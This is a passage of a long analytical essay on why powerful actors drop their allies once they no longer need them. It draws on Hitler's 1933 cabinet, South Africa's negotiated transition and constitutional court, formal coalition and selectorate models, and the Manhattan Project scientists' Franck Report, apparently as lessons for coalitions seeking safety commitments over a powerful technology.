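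The conservatives mistakenly judged their power by the number of cabinet seats they held. Their nine ministers could outvote the three Nazis, but one of those three, Göring, commanded the police. A majority on any governing body, including a company's board or a trust that oversees a company, has power only to the extent that it can make the people who carry out decisions obey it.

### Deceived, or willing?

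Beck and Jones describe a long dispute over why the conservatives behaved as they did. Hans Mommsen held that they let themselves be duped into thinking they could control Hitler, though he also stressed how widely Germans shared responsibility for the regime's crimes. Fritz Fischer argued that an "alliance of elites" that had persisted from before the First World War turned to Hitler for help in destroying democracy. Henry Turner doubted this and blamed a small circle of men who rescued the Nazi party when it was close to collapse. Heinrich August Winkler likewise argues that the men around Hindenburg had other options but chose Hitler.

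The cabinet minutes are strong evidence that Hitler did not simply deceive his conservative partners, since Papen himself proposed giving up parliament. In February 1933 Ernst Oberfohren, who led the DNVP's deputies, publicly promised an enabling act that would send the Reichstag home for a year or two. Not everyone in the party misread what would result. At a meeting of its deputies on 20 March, Eduard Stadtler warned that the bill would reduce them to guests of the Nazis, and he proposed joining the Nazis outright.

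Hugenberg supposedly admitted soon after taking office that he had made the biggest mistake of his life, but Ullrich finds the story hard to believe, since Hugenberg was as confident as Papen that he could steer Hitler. The conservative partners do seem to have been wrong about that. Parliamentary government ended, as they had expected and wanted, but its end removed the one place where they might have found allies against Hitler.

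## South Africa, 1990 to 1997: partners protected by a constitution and a court

South Africa's negotiators created a court to enforce the legal limits they agreed on, whereas no court enforced the limits that Hitler's partners relied on. In 1996 the South African court refused to approve a constitution that the ruling party, the African National Congress (ANC), had defended. The ANC is the lead actor in this case, and none of its partners was a safety coalition. It first shared power with an old enemy, the National Party, which had governed since 1948 and built apartheid, the system of white minority rule and racial segregation. It also had long-standing allies in the trade union federation Cosatu and the South African Communist Party (SACP).

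### Why the enemies needed each other

In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC and agreed to negotiate. His government controlled the army and the civil service but had no chance of winning an election in which black South Africans could vote. The ANC could expect to win one, but victory would not give it control of the state.

Joe Slovo, the SACP's chairman and a former chief of staff of the ANC's military wing, told his own side that even with 70 per cent of the vote, the ANC would face the same civil servants, judges, soldiers and police the day after the election as the day before (Carlin 1992, *ANC radical softens his line*). He proposed sharing power for perhaps three to five years, guaranteeing officials' jobs and pensions, and granting amnesties. People called this the sunset clause because the arrangement would expire. The ANC also had no civil service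 of its own ready to take over, as We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* points out, and Slovo thought it safer to work with the old bureaucracy than to risk sabotage.

Pallo Jordan, another ANC leader, replied that the ANC would be "building its own funeral pyre" by adopting these proposals, according to Green Left's *Winning democracy in South Africa*, but Slovo's side won the argument.

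The two sides nearly failed to agree on who should write the new constitution. The ANC held that only elected representatives could do so, while the government feared that an elected majority would ignore the interests of the government's supporters. Under the 1993 compromise, as the Constitutional Court later described it, an interim constitution would take effect first, and a coalition would govern under it. The parliament elected under it would then write the final constitution, but the text had to comply with principles that the negotiators had agreed beforehand. It would have no force until a new court certified that it complied.

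### What the guarantees gave

The South African government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, Act 200 of 1993* (1993), the interim constitution, protected the outgoing side in several ways:

- **Cabinet seats.** Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim a proportional share of the ministries, and a party with 80 could name a deputy president. The president decided which ministries each party got, and party leaders chose their own ministers. The cabinet had to bear in mind a "consensus-seeking spirit", but minority parties had no veto.
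- **Officials' jobs.** Civil servants, police and soldiers stayed in their posts, and the state could not cut their pensionable pay. Parliament could change their other terms of employment, and the government could merge or abolish departments.
- **The army.** One new force combined the old army, the ANC's fighters and the armies of the "homelands", territories that apartheid had set aside for black South Africans.
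- **The principles.** There were 34, covering such matters as fundamental rights, independent courts, provincial powers and a career civil service. One required the final constitution to keep the coalition arrangements until 30 April 1999.

The court had eleven judges, each serving a single seven-year term. The president appointed them with the cabinet's agreement, choosing six from candidates nominated by a judicial commission. He could remove a judge only if the commission found misbehaviour, incapacity or incompetence and both houses of parliament asked for the removal. The ANC could therefore influence who joined the court but could not easily dismiss judges who ruled against it.

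### Out of the cabinet and into court

In the election of April 1994 the ANC won 63 per cent of the vote and the National Party just under 21 per cent. Nelson Mandela became president. De Klerk joined his cabinet as a deputy president, and six of de Klerk's colleagues also joined the cabinet.

The ANC fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed to adopt a final constitution, which gave the National Party leverage. On 8 May 1996 the Constitutional Assembly, made up of both houses of parliament, adopted the text with about 86 per cent in favour. National Party votes were crucial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *De Klerk to Pull Party Out of S. African Government*. The next day, de Klerk announced that his ministers would leave the government on 30 June, almost three years before their guarantee ran out.

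De Klerk told reporters that his party's influence in the cabinet had been declining and that the ANC increasingly behaved as if it no longer needed multi-party government (Deseret News, *National Party pulls out of Mandela's government*). According to the Independent's *National Party steps out of SA coalition*, the party left mainly because there would be no power-sharing after 1999. Political insiders told the Los Angeles Times that de Klerk also wanted to stop his party from splintering. The party may well have been losing arguments in cabinet, but the evidence is mostly its own complaint. Nobody dismissed its ministers, and Mandela said beforehand that their departure would be regrettable. At most, the party faced the mildest degree of exclusion and then left voluntarily.

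On 1 July, the day after the ministers left, the Constitutional Court began hearing objections to the text. The National Party objected, although it had voted for the constitution. The Zulu-based Inkatha Freedom Party also objected, and argued its case together with the province of KwaZulu-Natal. The ANC supported the Assembly's defence of the text.

On 6 September the judges unanimously refused to certify the constitutional text. They found that it made the constitution too easy to amend and failed to entrench the bill of rights. They also found that it shielded ordinary laws from review and gave too little independence to the Auditor-General, the Public Service Commission and the Public Protector, who investigates official misconduct. The judges found the question of provincial powers the hardest, and concluded that these powers were substantially weaker than under the interim constitution.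 They added that these defects should not be difficult to correct.

The Assembly revised the text, and the Constitutional Court certified it on 4 December. In *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996), the judges found that the revision had strengthened the Public Service Commission. They found that provincial powers were still weaker than under the interim constitution, but no longer substantially so.

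The National Party lost its cabinet seats and deputy presidency when it left the government, because the interim constitution gave them only to parties that chose to take part. Its seats in parliament, the bill of rights, the provinces' powers and the officials' protections survived because none of them depended on the party being in government. Officials and provinces could also defend their own rights themselves. But these protections did not guarantee that the old order would keep control of the state. The two sides had agreed to cut the army from 135,000 to 75,000 by 1999, clearly intending to change its racial and political make-up.

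### Wantchekon's model of a credible bargain

Wantchekon (2000), in *Credible Power-Sharing Agreements*, proposes a way for rivals to overcome the commitment problem. His model has two parties that care only about holding office, in a country close to anarchy. Each controls resources that government needs, such as soldiers and skilled officials, and office is worth nothing if either party withholds everything. The parties can keep fighting or hold an election under an agreement that divides power according to the result.

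Suppose first that a trusted authority can enforce the agreement. Each party will accept democracy only if its share is worth at least as much as what it expects to get from continued conflict. Even a clear winner must therefore concede some power to the loser.

Without such an authority, the winner may try to take everything. Wantchekon's solution is for both parties to place some of their resources under joint control before the election, for instance by merging their armies. These joint institutions can then punish whichever party breaks the agreement. Let *g* be the value of office, *s* a party's agreed share, *p* the chance that an attempt to seize sole power succeeds, and *c* the cost that the joint institutions impose on a party that tries. The party keeps its word if:

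*s* × *g* ≥ *p* × *g* − *c*

If office is worth 100 and an attempt to seize it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a party with a 60 per cent share gets 60 by keeping the agreement and 80 minus the penalty by breaking it. A penalty of 20 is enough to deter that party, but a party with a 40 per cent share needs a penalty of 40. (Wantchekon's final inequality uses the larger share, but a penalty set that way would not deter the smaller party if its chance of success were the same.) Wantchekon concludes that joint control of the army can make the agreement hold for both sides. The penalty works only if both parties have contributed to the army, because an army that belongs to one party will not punish that party.

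Wantchekon points to changes in South Africa's armed forces, several of which came before the election. The agreement removed 23 senior officers, cut the military budget and set up a council through which the two sides jointly controlled the armed forces. The ANC dissolved its military wing and gained the right to appoint one in five army officers. By 1995, eleven former members of that wing had become generals in the new army.

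His other case is Lebanon, where a 1958 arrangement between Christians and Muslims broke down in 1975. The army could not enforce it because most officers were Maronite Christians and most soldiers were Muslims. He considers the 1989 Taif agreement as unfair to the Maronites as the earlier arrangement had been to Muslims, yet it had lasted a decade when he wrote. He attributes the difference to the 25,000 Syrian soldiers who backed it.

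The Syrian troops were an outside enforcer, so their case provides little evidence about whether joint control works. It does show a danger of relying on an enforcer stronger than everyone it polices. Syria approved appointments to parliament, placed its supporters in the army and intelligence services, and gained the power to have its critics punished.

The model also covers only a single election. In South Africa the elected government kept appointing officers and officials every year, and joint control could gradually become control by the winner. Wantchekon therefore gives a better explanation of why both sides signed than of why the bargain lasted. *Power sharing with weak institutions* (2024) models a threat that recurs periodically. In that model, bargaining fails if institutions are too weak. Above that threshold, weaker institutions lead to agreements that give the opposition more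 power. Generous terms may thus reflect distrust of the institutions meant to uphold them.

### Did the court make the difference?

Wantchekon bases his explanation on armies and hardly mentions the court. The old elite's remaining power certainly helps explain why the ANC accepted guarantees at all. In November 1992 its national executive wrote that the government commanded "vast state and military resources" and had the support of powerful economic forces. Investors still mattered in 1996, when the currency was weak and business leaders wanted the coalition to continue.

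But the old elite's power does not explain everything the judges achieved. The judges insisted on the Auditor-General's independence and the taxing powers of local councils, and the Assembly complied, though few generals or investors would have pressed the government on either issue.

Another possible explanation is that the two sides depended on each other. Jung and Shapiro, whose work Wantchekon cites, argue that reformers in the government and moderates in the opposition had both become identified with a successful transition and relied on one another for their political survival. This explains well why the talks survived so many deadlocks, but it explains less of what happened after May 1996. By then the constitution was nearly finished and the National Party was leaving, although the ANC still needed the old officials to run the state.

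The leaders' restraint is harder to assess. Slovo denied acting out of generosity and called his motives "purely selfish". Mandela (1996), in *Mandela Statement on NP's Withdrawal*, thanked de Klerk and his colleagues for their constructive role and said that national unity did not depend on "enforced coalitions". Politicians of all parties welcomed the September ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Delays S. African Constitution*. A government with less respect for the law might have ignored it, as Hitler's cabinet ignored the limits in the Enabling Act. But the ANC gave up little by obeying, because people had expected the ruling and the corrections were modest. The episode does not show what would have happened if the judges had blocked something the ANC badly wanted.

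Most plausibly, the old elite secured the guarantees because it still had power and the ANC needed its officials, and the court then kept some of them in force after the National Party left the government. The court probably could not have done this without a ruling party willing to obey it.

### Allies who kept their places and lost the policy

The ANC's own allies had no comparable protection, because they expected it to follow an economic policy that no court could enforce. Cosatu and the SACP were formally allied with the ANC, and communists such as Slovo sat on its national executive. The ANC had campaigned in the 1994 election on the Reconstruction and Development Programme, a set of social and development goals that the unions strongly supported.

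The unions still had influence in early 1996. The ANC supported them during a strike that spring, although business and the National Party urged it not to. The new constitution gave workers a right to strike without giving employers a right to lock them out. Cosatu defended this omission in court, and the judges accepted it.

In June 1996 the cabinet announced a new economic strategy, Growth, Employment and Redistribution, or Gear. The SACP complained in the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, that the government had called the strategy "non-negotiable". In a 1997 report, described in Green Left's *Despite criticism, COSATU sticks with ANC*, Cosatu said that the cabinet had introduced Gear two months before the ANC's own structures discussed it. Cosatu accused certain ministers of treating the alliance "with contempt" and argued that fiscal discipline had replaced the goals of the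 election platform. Cosatu also sat on a national council for economic and labour policy, but this gave it little say over the government's overall economic strategy.

Mandela conceded much of the complaint about consultation. According to another Mail & Guardian article, he said that the ANC had not consulted its allies enough and had itself learned of Gear only when it was almost complete. The SACP's initial position is less certain. A writer on Thought Leader, a South African blog site, recalls that the party supported Gear at first and opposed it later, but invites party members to correct this account.

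Cosatu and the SACP stayed in the alliance but were excluded from the decision, which they learned of late and could not change. It is less clear that the ANC ignored them because it needed them less. The small group that wrote Gear also bypassed most of the ANC, and a weak currency gave the government a separate reason to reassure investors.

The allies still had some leverage, since the ANC would need their members' votes again and Cosatu could call strikes. At a summit in September 1997, the three organisations agreed that "no policy is cast in stone". But that December, senior ANC leaders described Gear as official party policy, and Cosatu planned to spend much of the next year campaigning against it, according to *Cosatu to fight Gear* (ka'Nkosi, 1998). By October 1998, union pressure had won a greater emphasis on poverty relief. In return, Cosatu and the SACP agreed to stop attacking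 Gear in public, according to *Jobs Summit cements the alliance* (ka'Nkosi, 1998).

Whether a group got the policy it wanted no longer depended on whether it held office. The SACP (1997) noted that big business, which no longer had the National Party in the cabinet to speak for it, welcomed Gear.

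## Why winners drop their allies: the formal models

Besides Wantchekon's model of a credible bargain, economists and political scientists have built many others, mostly to explain how dictators gain and keep power. None of these models requires a malicious ruler. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, point out that the main ones give dictators the same desires as elected politicians, who face tighter constraints. The models also simplify real governments. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, warn that a game between a dictator and one subordinate captures a dictatorship only as well as a game between a principal and an agent captures a firm.

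### The commitment problem, step by step

Suppose decisive control over the technology is worth 100 to a leader who has a 20 per cent chance of winning it alone. Potential allies could raise her chance to 60 per cent, but helping her would leave them worse off by 10.

1. The leader promises the allies a share worth 30 if she wins. If they believe her, both sides gain. The allies expect 18 (60 per cent of 30) for an outlay of 10, and the leader expects 42 (60 per cent of the remaining 70) instead of 20.
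2. The allies give their help and cannot take it back.
3. The leader wins. Keeping her promise now leaves her with 70. Breaking it leaves her with 100, minus any penalty she suffers for it. If the penalty is below 30, she does better by breaking her word.
4. Allies who foresee this refuse to help in the first place. They get nothing, and the leader is back to an expected 20.

The leader may be sincere when she makes the promise. If nobody believes her, her expected gain falls from 42 to 20, so she too has a reason to look for a penalty for breaking the promise that she could not escape.

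Gehlbach and colleagues note that independent high courts can supply such penalties in democracies. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) include enforcement in their definition of power-sharing, so a deal has to set up a way of enforcing the division of spoils as well as the division itself. Most of the models are about what could enforce a deal in a place without courts.

### Coalitions that hold because members fear the next round

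*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) gives the allies' fear of each other as one reason. The finished version of the model appeared in 2008. Each member of a group has a fixed amount of power, such as soldiers or votes. Any subgroup with more than a set share of the total power (one half under simple majority rule) can expel the others. Expelled members never return, and the survivors may split again under the same rule. When the expulsions stop, the remaining members divide a fixed prize in proportion to their power.

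Everyone therefore prefers a smaller coalition, as long as they are still in it at the end. A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup is both strong enough to expel the rest and self-enforcing itself. Applying this definition means starting with the smallest groups and working up.

A pair with unequal power never lasts, because the stronger member expels the weaker and takes everything. But three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 form a stable coalition, even without trust or a court to enforce agreements. Any two of them could expel the third, since even 3 and 4 together outweigh 5, but the weaker of the two would be expelled next, so it refuses to join. No member is strong enough to expel the other two alone.

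Suppose a fourth member joins with a power of 10. It is twice as strong as anyone else, but the original three have a combined power of 12 and can expel it. They also have good reason to, because the newcomer is stronger than any two of them combined. If two of them helped it expel the third, it could then expel them both. The original three are safe with each other, so they expel the newcomer.

Gehlbach and colleagues repeat a historical parallel proposed for this model. Lavrentii Beria, the Soviet security chief, was arguably the strongest of Stalin's lieutenants, and the others eliminated him after Stalin died. In the model, adding Stalin as a fifth member with a power of 20 makes the whole group stable. The other four could overthrow him only by acting together, and Beria would not join them because he would be their next victim.

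Strong members are not always expelled. With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three strongest members form a stable coalition and expel the weakest. A member's fate depends on whether the others would be safe with it afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore suggest that a strong member may want to "give up their guns" to be acceptable. If the member with 10 in the earlier example cut its power to 4.5, it could no longer outweigh any two of the others. The members with 3 and 4 would then prefer it to the member with 5, because they would hold larger shares of a coalition with total power 11.5 than of one with 12.

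Requiring more than a simple majority for expulsion can make weak members less safe. In the trio of 3, 4 and 5, the member with 3 is safe under simple majority rule but loses its place if expulsion requires more than 60 per cent of the power. The members with 4 and 5 can still expel it, since they hold 75 per cent. Their partnership is now stable, because the stronger partner has only 56 per cent of their combined power and cannot expel the weaker.

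### A precise meaning for decisive control

If the third member's power rises from 5 to 6, the trio stays together and that member's share of the prize rises from 42 to 46 per cent. The other two, with a combined power of 7, can still outvote it. If its power reaches 8, it outweighs them, expels them both and takes the whole prize.

A lead actor has decisive control once its share of the total power passes the threshold for expelling everyone else. In the example, the threshold is just above 7. The allies get little warning from how they are treated as the lead actor nears the threshold, because until then they lose only a few points of their share. A lead actor can also cross the threshold without growing. If the member with 3 leaves the original trio, the member with 5 outweighs the only partner left. The Nazis gained their majority in the Reichstag this way, when the government shut out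 the Communist deputies.

The members with 3 and 4 could together expel the growing member while it is still at 6, but the weakest has no reason to help because it loses either way. If they expel the growing member, the member with 4 then expels the member with 3. If they do nothing, the growing member will expel them both. This may be part of why Khomeini's allies failed to unite, since each feared its nearest rival at least as much as it feared him. A court that could guarantee the weakest member's place would have made an alliance possible.

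The model holds power fixed, so it does not explain the growth in this example. Acemoglu and colleagues show that small changes in power usually do not change the ruling coalition, but their model does not let members invest in becoming stronger, as Khomeini's followers did when they founded the Revolutionary Guard. The model also assumes that members know each other's strength exactly and look several moves ahead. The Tudeh did neither very well when it helped the clerics against the liberals and expected the left to take their place.

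### The odds for a challenger's early supporters

In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002), Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and two colleagues model exclusion from the position of someone deciding whether to back a newcomer. The model's two main quantities are the size of the selectorate (*S*) and the size of the winning coalition (*W*). The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest number of them whose support keeps a leader in office. A leader can spend money on private rewards for the winning coalition or on public goods, which benefit everyone.

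A challenger needs supporters to take office, but he does not yet know which members of the selectorate will suit him best as long-term partners. This fit, called "affinity", covers anything from friendship to shared ideology. Once in office, he learns who has the most affinity for him and rebuilds his coalition from those people, because they are the hardest for the next challenger to lure away. His early supporters cannot commit to him either, because they may find that they dislike him. When they choose whether to back him, each has a *W*/*S* chance of being kept, where *W* is the size of the winning coalition and *S* is the size of the selectorate.

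If a leader needs the support of 10 people out of a selectorate of 100, an early supporter has a 10 per cent chance of a lasting place, so the new leader will keep, on average, one of the 10 people who brought him to power.

These odds also protect incumbents. Suppose the current leader pays each of her ten supporters 10 a year, and they value next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's. Staying loyal is worth 100 to each of them. A defector has a one in ten chance of receiving the same income from the challenger from next year on, which is worth only 9, so the challenger would have to pay more than 91 upfront to win one over. If the selectorate had only 20 members, the chance of being kept would rise to one half and the necessary payment would fall to just over 55. In *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a Harvard Growth Lab talk on the theory, the speaker imagines the challenger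 inviting his supporters to "rob the palace blind" today because he cannot credibly offer them a place tomorrow. Early supporters should therefore take as much of their reward as possible before or during the victory.

*W*/*S* depends on strong assumptions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat all members of the selectorate as equally useful and as having the same tastes, and they focus on cases where affinity is very small. A real leader often knows before victory who agrees with him and who has skills he cannot replace. For example, *W*/*S* would not have described the chances of South Africa's old officials, whom the ANC could not replace. It works better as a starting estimate for a supporter with no special skill or tie to the leader. An ally already known to disagree with the leader should expect worse odds.

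Leaders learn about their supporters gradually, over years. A new coalition is least secure early on, and the members who survive that period become steadily safer.

### Small gains and an empty threat

Both of these models cover only briefly the period in which a leader stops needing allies. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* focuses on that period. The ruler can use his position to gain power at the coalition's expense, and the coalition can defend itself by threatening a coup. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while that threat is credible, and established once the ruler has gained so much power that it no longer is.

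Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, work out when the threat is credible. They start from the share of power that a government needs in order to survive. Say that it is 60 per cent. A ruler who holds 30 per cent himself must recruit allies with another 30. The rest of the country's notables together hold 70 per cent, so they could also govern without him. If his own share grows to 45 per cent, he still needs allies, but the others now hold only 55 per cent and cannot form a government that excludes him. Above 60 per cent he needs nobody. Decisive control has the same meaning here as in the coalition model, but the allies' position weakens well before the ruler reaches it, because they lose the ability to replace him before they lose the ability to obstruct him. (Boix and Svolik analyse only the range in which he is replaceable.)

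Within that range, an ally who is thinking of rebelling has to guess what the others will do. Let *b* be the reward that the ruler pays to a loyal ally, *r* the punishment for joining a failed rebellion, and *q* the share of allies who must join for a rebellion to succeed. A loyal ally gets *b* if the ruler survives and nothing if he falls. A rebel gets whatever the challenger offers, minus *r* if the rebellion fails. Each ally has only a rough idea of how good the challenger's offer is, and so of how many others it will tempt. For an ally on the borderline, the chance of failure works out as *q*. Loyalty is then worth *q* × *b*, and rebellion is worth the offer minus *q* × *r*. The ally rebels if:

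offer > *q* × (*b* + *r*)

Suppose that half of the allies must join a rebellion for it to succeed, the ruler's reward *b* is 4 and the punishment is 6. Allies desert an honest ruler only for an offer above 5. If he stops paying them, *b* falls to zero and any offer above 3 is enough. A challenger who offers 4 will therefore bring down a ruler who cheats but not one who keeps his word, which is what the allies need. If the ruler becomes stronger, so that nine-tenths of the allies must join, even unpaid allies will rebel only for an offer above 5.4. The challenger's offer of 4 then attracts nobody, and the ruler can cheat safely.

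The ruler can cheat his allies more easily if he does it one group at a time. Boix and Svolik treat all allies alike, but their payoffs suggest how this would work. With *q* at one half and an offer of 4, allies who still receive their reward stay loyal. If the cheated group makes up less than half of the coalition, its members know that a rebellion would fail and that they would be punished for it, so they don't rebel either. The ruler can then use what he took from them to strengthen himself before he cheats the next group.

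Secrecy makes gradual gains even easier. In the model, a crisis sometimes leaves the government with nothing to share, and allies who receive nothing cannot tell whether the crisis is real or the ruler has kept their share. If they rebelled after every bad year, they would overthrow honest rulers and take large risks for nothing, but always accepting the ruler's explanation would let him rob them indefinitely. Because rebellion is too drastic a response to a small and uncertain breach, a ruler runs the least risk by taking a little at a time.

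Councils, parties and legislatures can help even in a dictatorship, because regular meetings under known rules let the allies see what the ruler is doing. This makes it harder for him to hide what he did, and makes the allies less likely to revolt over something he did not do. Boix and Svolik add that this works only while the allies' threat to revolt is credible, and that rulers abandon such institutions once power has shifted far enough in their favour. Meng sets a stricter condition in *Accessing the State*, arguing that an institution restrains a leader only if it gives other members of the elite access to the state, so that they could become challengers themselves.

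Cutting an ally off from information is therefore a more serious form of exclusion than it appears, because an ally who can no longer observe the lead actor does not know when to use its remaining leverage. A coalition that accepts the loss of reports because it still holds its posts may be giving up the more useful of the two.

The assumption that allies can only rebel or submit fits a dictatorship better than a company or a democracy. Employees can strike, investors can sell and anyone can go to the press. These penalties are less risky for the ally than a coup, so it can use them against smaller breaches. But if the penalties are too weak to hurt the lead actor, it can ignore them, just as a strong ruler can ignore threats of rebellion.

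### Why a leader might want to be removable

The commitment problem also hurts the leader, and this is the starting point of Roger Myerson's model in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008). Leaders fight for control of an island that yields a steady revenue, and each recruits captains by promising to pay them after the victory. New challengers arrive at random intervals, so the winner will eventually need captains again, but between battles he would like to keep their pay for himself.

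Whether the captains believe him depends on what happens when he cheats one of them. An absolute leader deals with each captain separately, and only the cheated captain deserts him. A leader with a weak court has his captains in one place, so they all hear of the cheating and refuse to fight for him again. He can still keep the island's revenue until the next challenger arrives, whereas a strong court would remove him at once.

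In Myerson's example, revenue is 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and each battle costs each captain 5.

| Type of leader | Consequence of cheating one captain | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | That captain deserts | About 12 captains |
| With a weak court | All captains desert before the next battle | About 16 |
| With a strong court | Immediate removal | About 38 |

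In this example, competition between leaders settles at 30 captains on each side. The winner must pay each captain 2.5 a year, which takes 75 of his 90 in annual revenue. If he keeps that promise, his future income is worth 100 in today's terms. If he has a weak court, cheating is worth 360, because he keeps all the revenue until the next challenge. The captains can foresee this, so none of them will fight for him. If he has a strong court, cheating is worth nothing, so the captains believe his promise and he has an even chance of winning the island. Giving his supporters the power to depose him therefore raises the value of his prospects before the battle from nothing to 50.

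A court strong enough to remove a leader could presumably also demand the remaining 15. Myerson answers that the outcome depends on what the captains expect of each other. Each wants to support the leader as long as he thinks the others will. A leader who addresses them before their first battle can try to set their expectations at the pay they need and no higher. If the captains instead insist on equal shares, every recruit becomes more expensive and they prefer a smaller group. In the example, competition between such groups leads to groups of 18 members instead of 30.

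Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations matter this much. They argue that when people must risk their lives to rebel, the distribution of power and the rewards on offer determine whether a rebellion happens. The Enabling Act's unenforced limits do show that a court needs real power behind it. But Hitler's conservative ministers could have insisted on the president's role in legislation, and none of them was willing to go first. Expectations about what colleagues will do can stop people from using a restraint even when they have the power to use it.

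Myerson's argument implies that allies should ask for the power to remove a leader before they back him, and make sure that he cannot take it away once he has won. The leader has a reason to accept a strong court before the battle, when he needs recruits, but would gladly be rid of it afterwards. The model assumes that a strong court keeps its power after the victory and that challengers keep coming. As the expected rate of challenges approaches zero, so does the number of captains that a weak court can hold together, because a leader who foresees no further battles has little reason to fear losing their support. If a victory ended competition for good, only the power of removal would protect the allies.

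### Allies who want a policy

In almost all of these models, allies want a share of something divisible, usually money or posts. But many political allies want the leader to carry out a particular policy, and a safety coalition does by definition. Such a policy is a public good, so people outside the winning coalition benefit from it as much as those inside. An excluded ally therefore loses less than in the models, provided the leader still carries out the policy.

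The selectorate model gives a rough idea of when a leader will provide a public good instead of paying off her supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader with $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person. If she needs only 10 supporters, she can give them $100 each, and they prefer the cash. If she needs 100, she can give them only $10 each, and they prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two are worth the same. An ally who wants a policy should therefore care how many people the leader must keep satisfied after she wins, even if the ally is not one of them.

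Lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023) make a related point about supporters who do not know whether they will be kept. Suppose that a challenger has 200 to spend and a selectorate of 100, and that a public good costing 60 is worth 1 to each member. If he spends everything on his coalition, an average member of the selectorate can expect 2, whatever the coalition's size. If he buys the public good and shares out the remaining 140, that member can expect 2.4. Such a supporter should press for the public good whenever it costs less than the number of people in the selectorate, which here is 100. But the challenger can break a promise of a public good as easily as a promise of a post. The supporter can count on the public good only if the challenger delivers it on taking office or will still need enough people who want it.

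Caring about policy also weakens an ally's bargaining position before the victory. In the example of the commitment problem, the allies gave up 10 to help the leader, and their help raised her chance of winning by 40 percentage points. If her victory is worth over 25 more to them than a rival's because of how she would govern, they will help her without any promise. This solves the commitment problem for her, because she no longer needs them to believe her. She has no reason to offer them a court, a veto or even a post, and if she correctly guesses how strongly they prefer her to the rival, she can safely refuse when they ask.

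Excluded allies are then rewarded only through the policies the winner chooses. Some policies are easy to check from outside, such as whether she has signed a ban. But safety rules for a complicated technology usually need people to apply them to each new case and notice when they have stopped working. An excluded ally would still benefit from good rules, but would struggle to find out whether anyone was following them.

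## The atomic scientists and the United States government, 1939 to 1954

The physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb were a safety coalition, unlike the allies in Iran, Germany and South Africa. They feared that Nazi Germany would build the weapon first, and they thought it would be less dangerous in American hands. They gave the government the idea and then worked on the bomb for several years. By the summer of 1945, Germany had surrendered and the bomb was nearly ready, and some of the physicists wanted a say in what the government did with it.

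### A warning without conditions

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany in 1933, was the first to see how a nuclear chain reaction might work. In 1939 he drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt for Albert Einstein, a more famous refugee, to sign. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. He suggested that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted to stay in contact with the physicists, secure a supply of ore and find money for experiments.

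Einstein asked for access and funds but set no terms for how the government might use a bomb. In 1939 nobody knew whether one could be built, and bargaining over its use would have seemed absurd when Germany might be ahead. The physicists were allies who preferred one actor to its rival so strongly that they helped it without any promise in return.

The army took over the work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves compartmentalized the project so that workers learned only what their jobs required, could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors, and needed his permission to travel between sites. J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, insisted on weekly scientific meetings there, an exception to this policy.

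Secrecy had an obvious military purpose, but it also kept many workers from knowing they were making a bomb, which left few people in a position to object. The scientists accepted limits on information while the government still depended on them, well before it had a weapon.

The atomic scientists could still have stopped working. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, but almost nobody followed him. The United States was still at war with Japan, and most of the scientists at first supported the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki (Garisto 2021, *December 1945*).

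### The Franck Report

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, formed the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb's use and on atomic policy after the war. The physicists Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton served as its Scientific Panel. At a meeting on 31 May, Lawrence suggested a demonstration to persuade Japan to surrender. The Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* lists the reasons for rejecting the idea: the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and a demonstration would lose the shock of surprise. The committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning.

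Compton reported this to the project's laboratory in Chicago, where opposition was strongest. According to the CERN Courier, the laboratory had largely solved its major problems and the pace of work had slowed. This gave the Chicago scientists time to think about politics, but it also meant the government needed them less than it needed the staff at Los Alamos.

Seven of them, under the physicist James Franck, wrote a report dated 11 June. The argument that Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, made was mainly about an arms race:

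1. The United States could not keep its monopoly. Foreign scientists knew the basic physics, and the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium. Other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight to ten.
2. A larger stockpile would not make American cities safe, because nuclear weapons greatly favoured whoever struck first.
3. Safety therefore required an international agreement with real inspection, and other countries would hardly trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning.
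4. The government should first show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It could use the bomb on Japan later if they and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

The committee added that if there was no hope of an agreement, the government had even more reason to wait, since any use or demonstration would start the arms race. The report was weaker on the harm that waiting could cause. The committee doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight, and said little about how many people might die if the war went on.

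Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton attached a note objecting that the committee had ignored the lives that using the bomb would probably save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of it, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall". Military censors later inked out parts of every copy.

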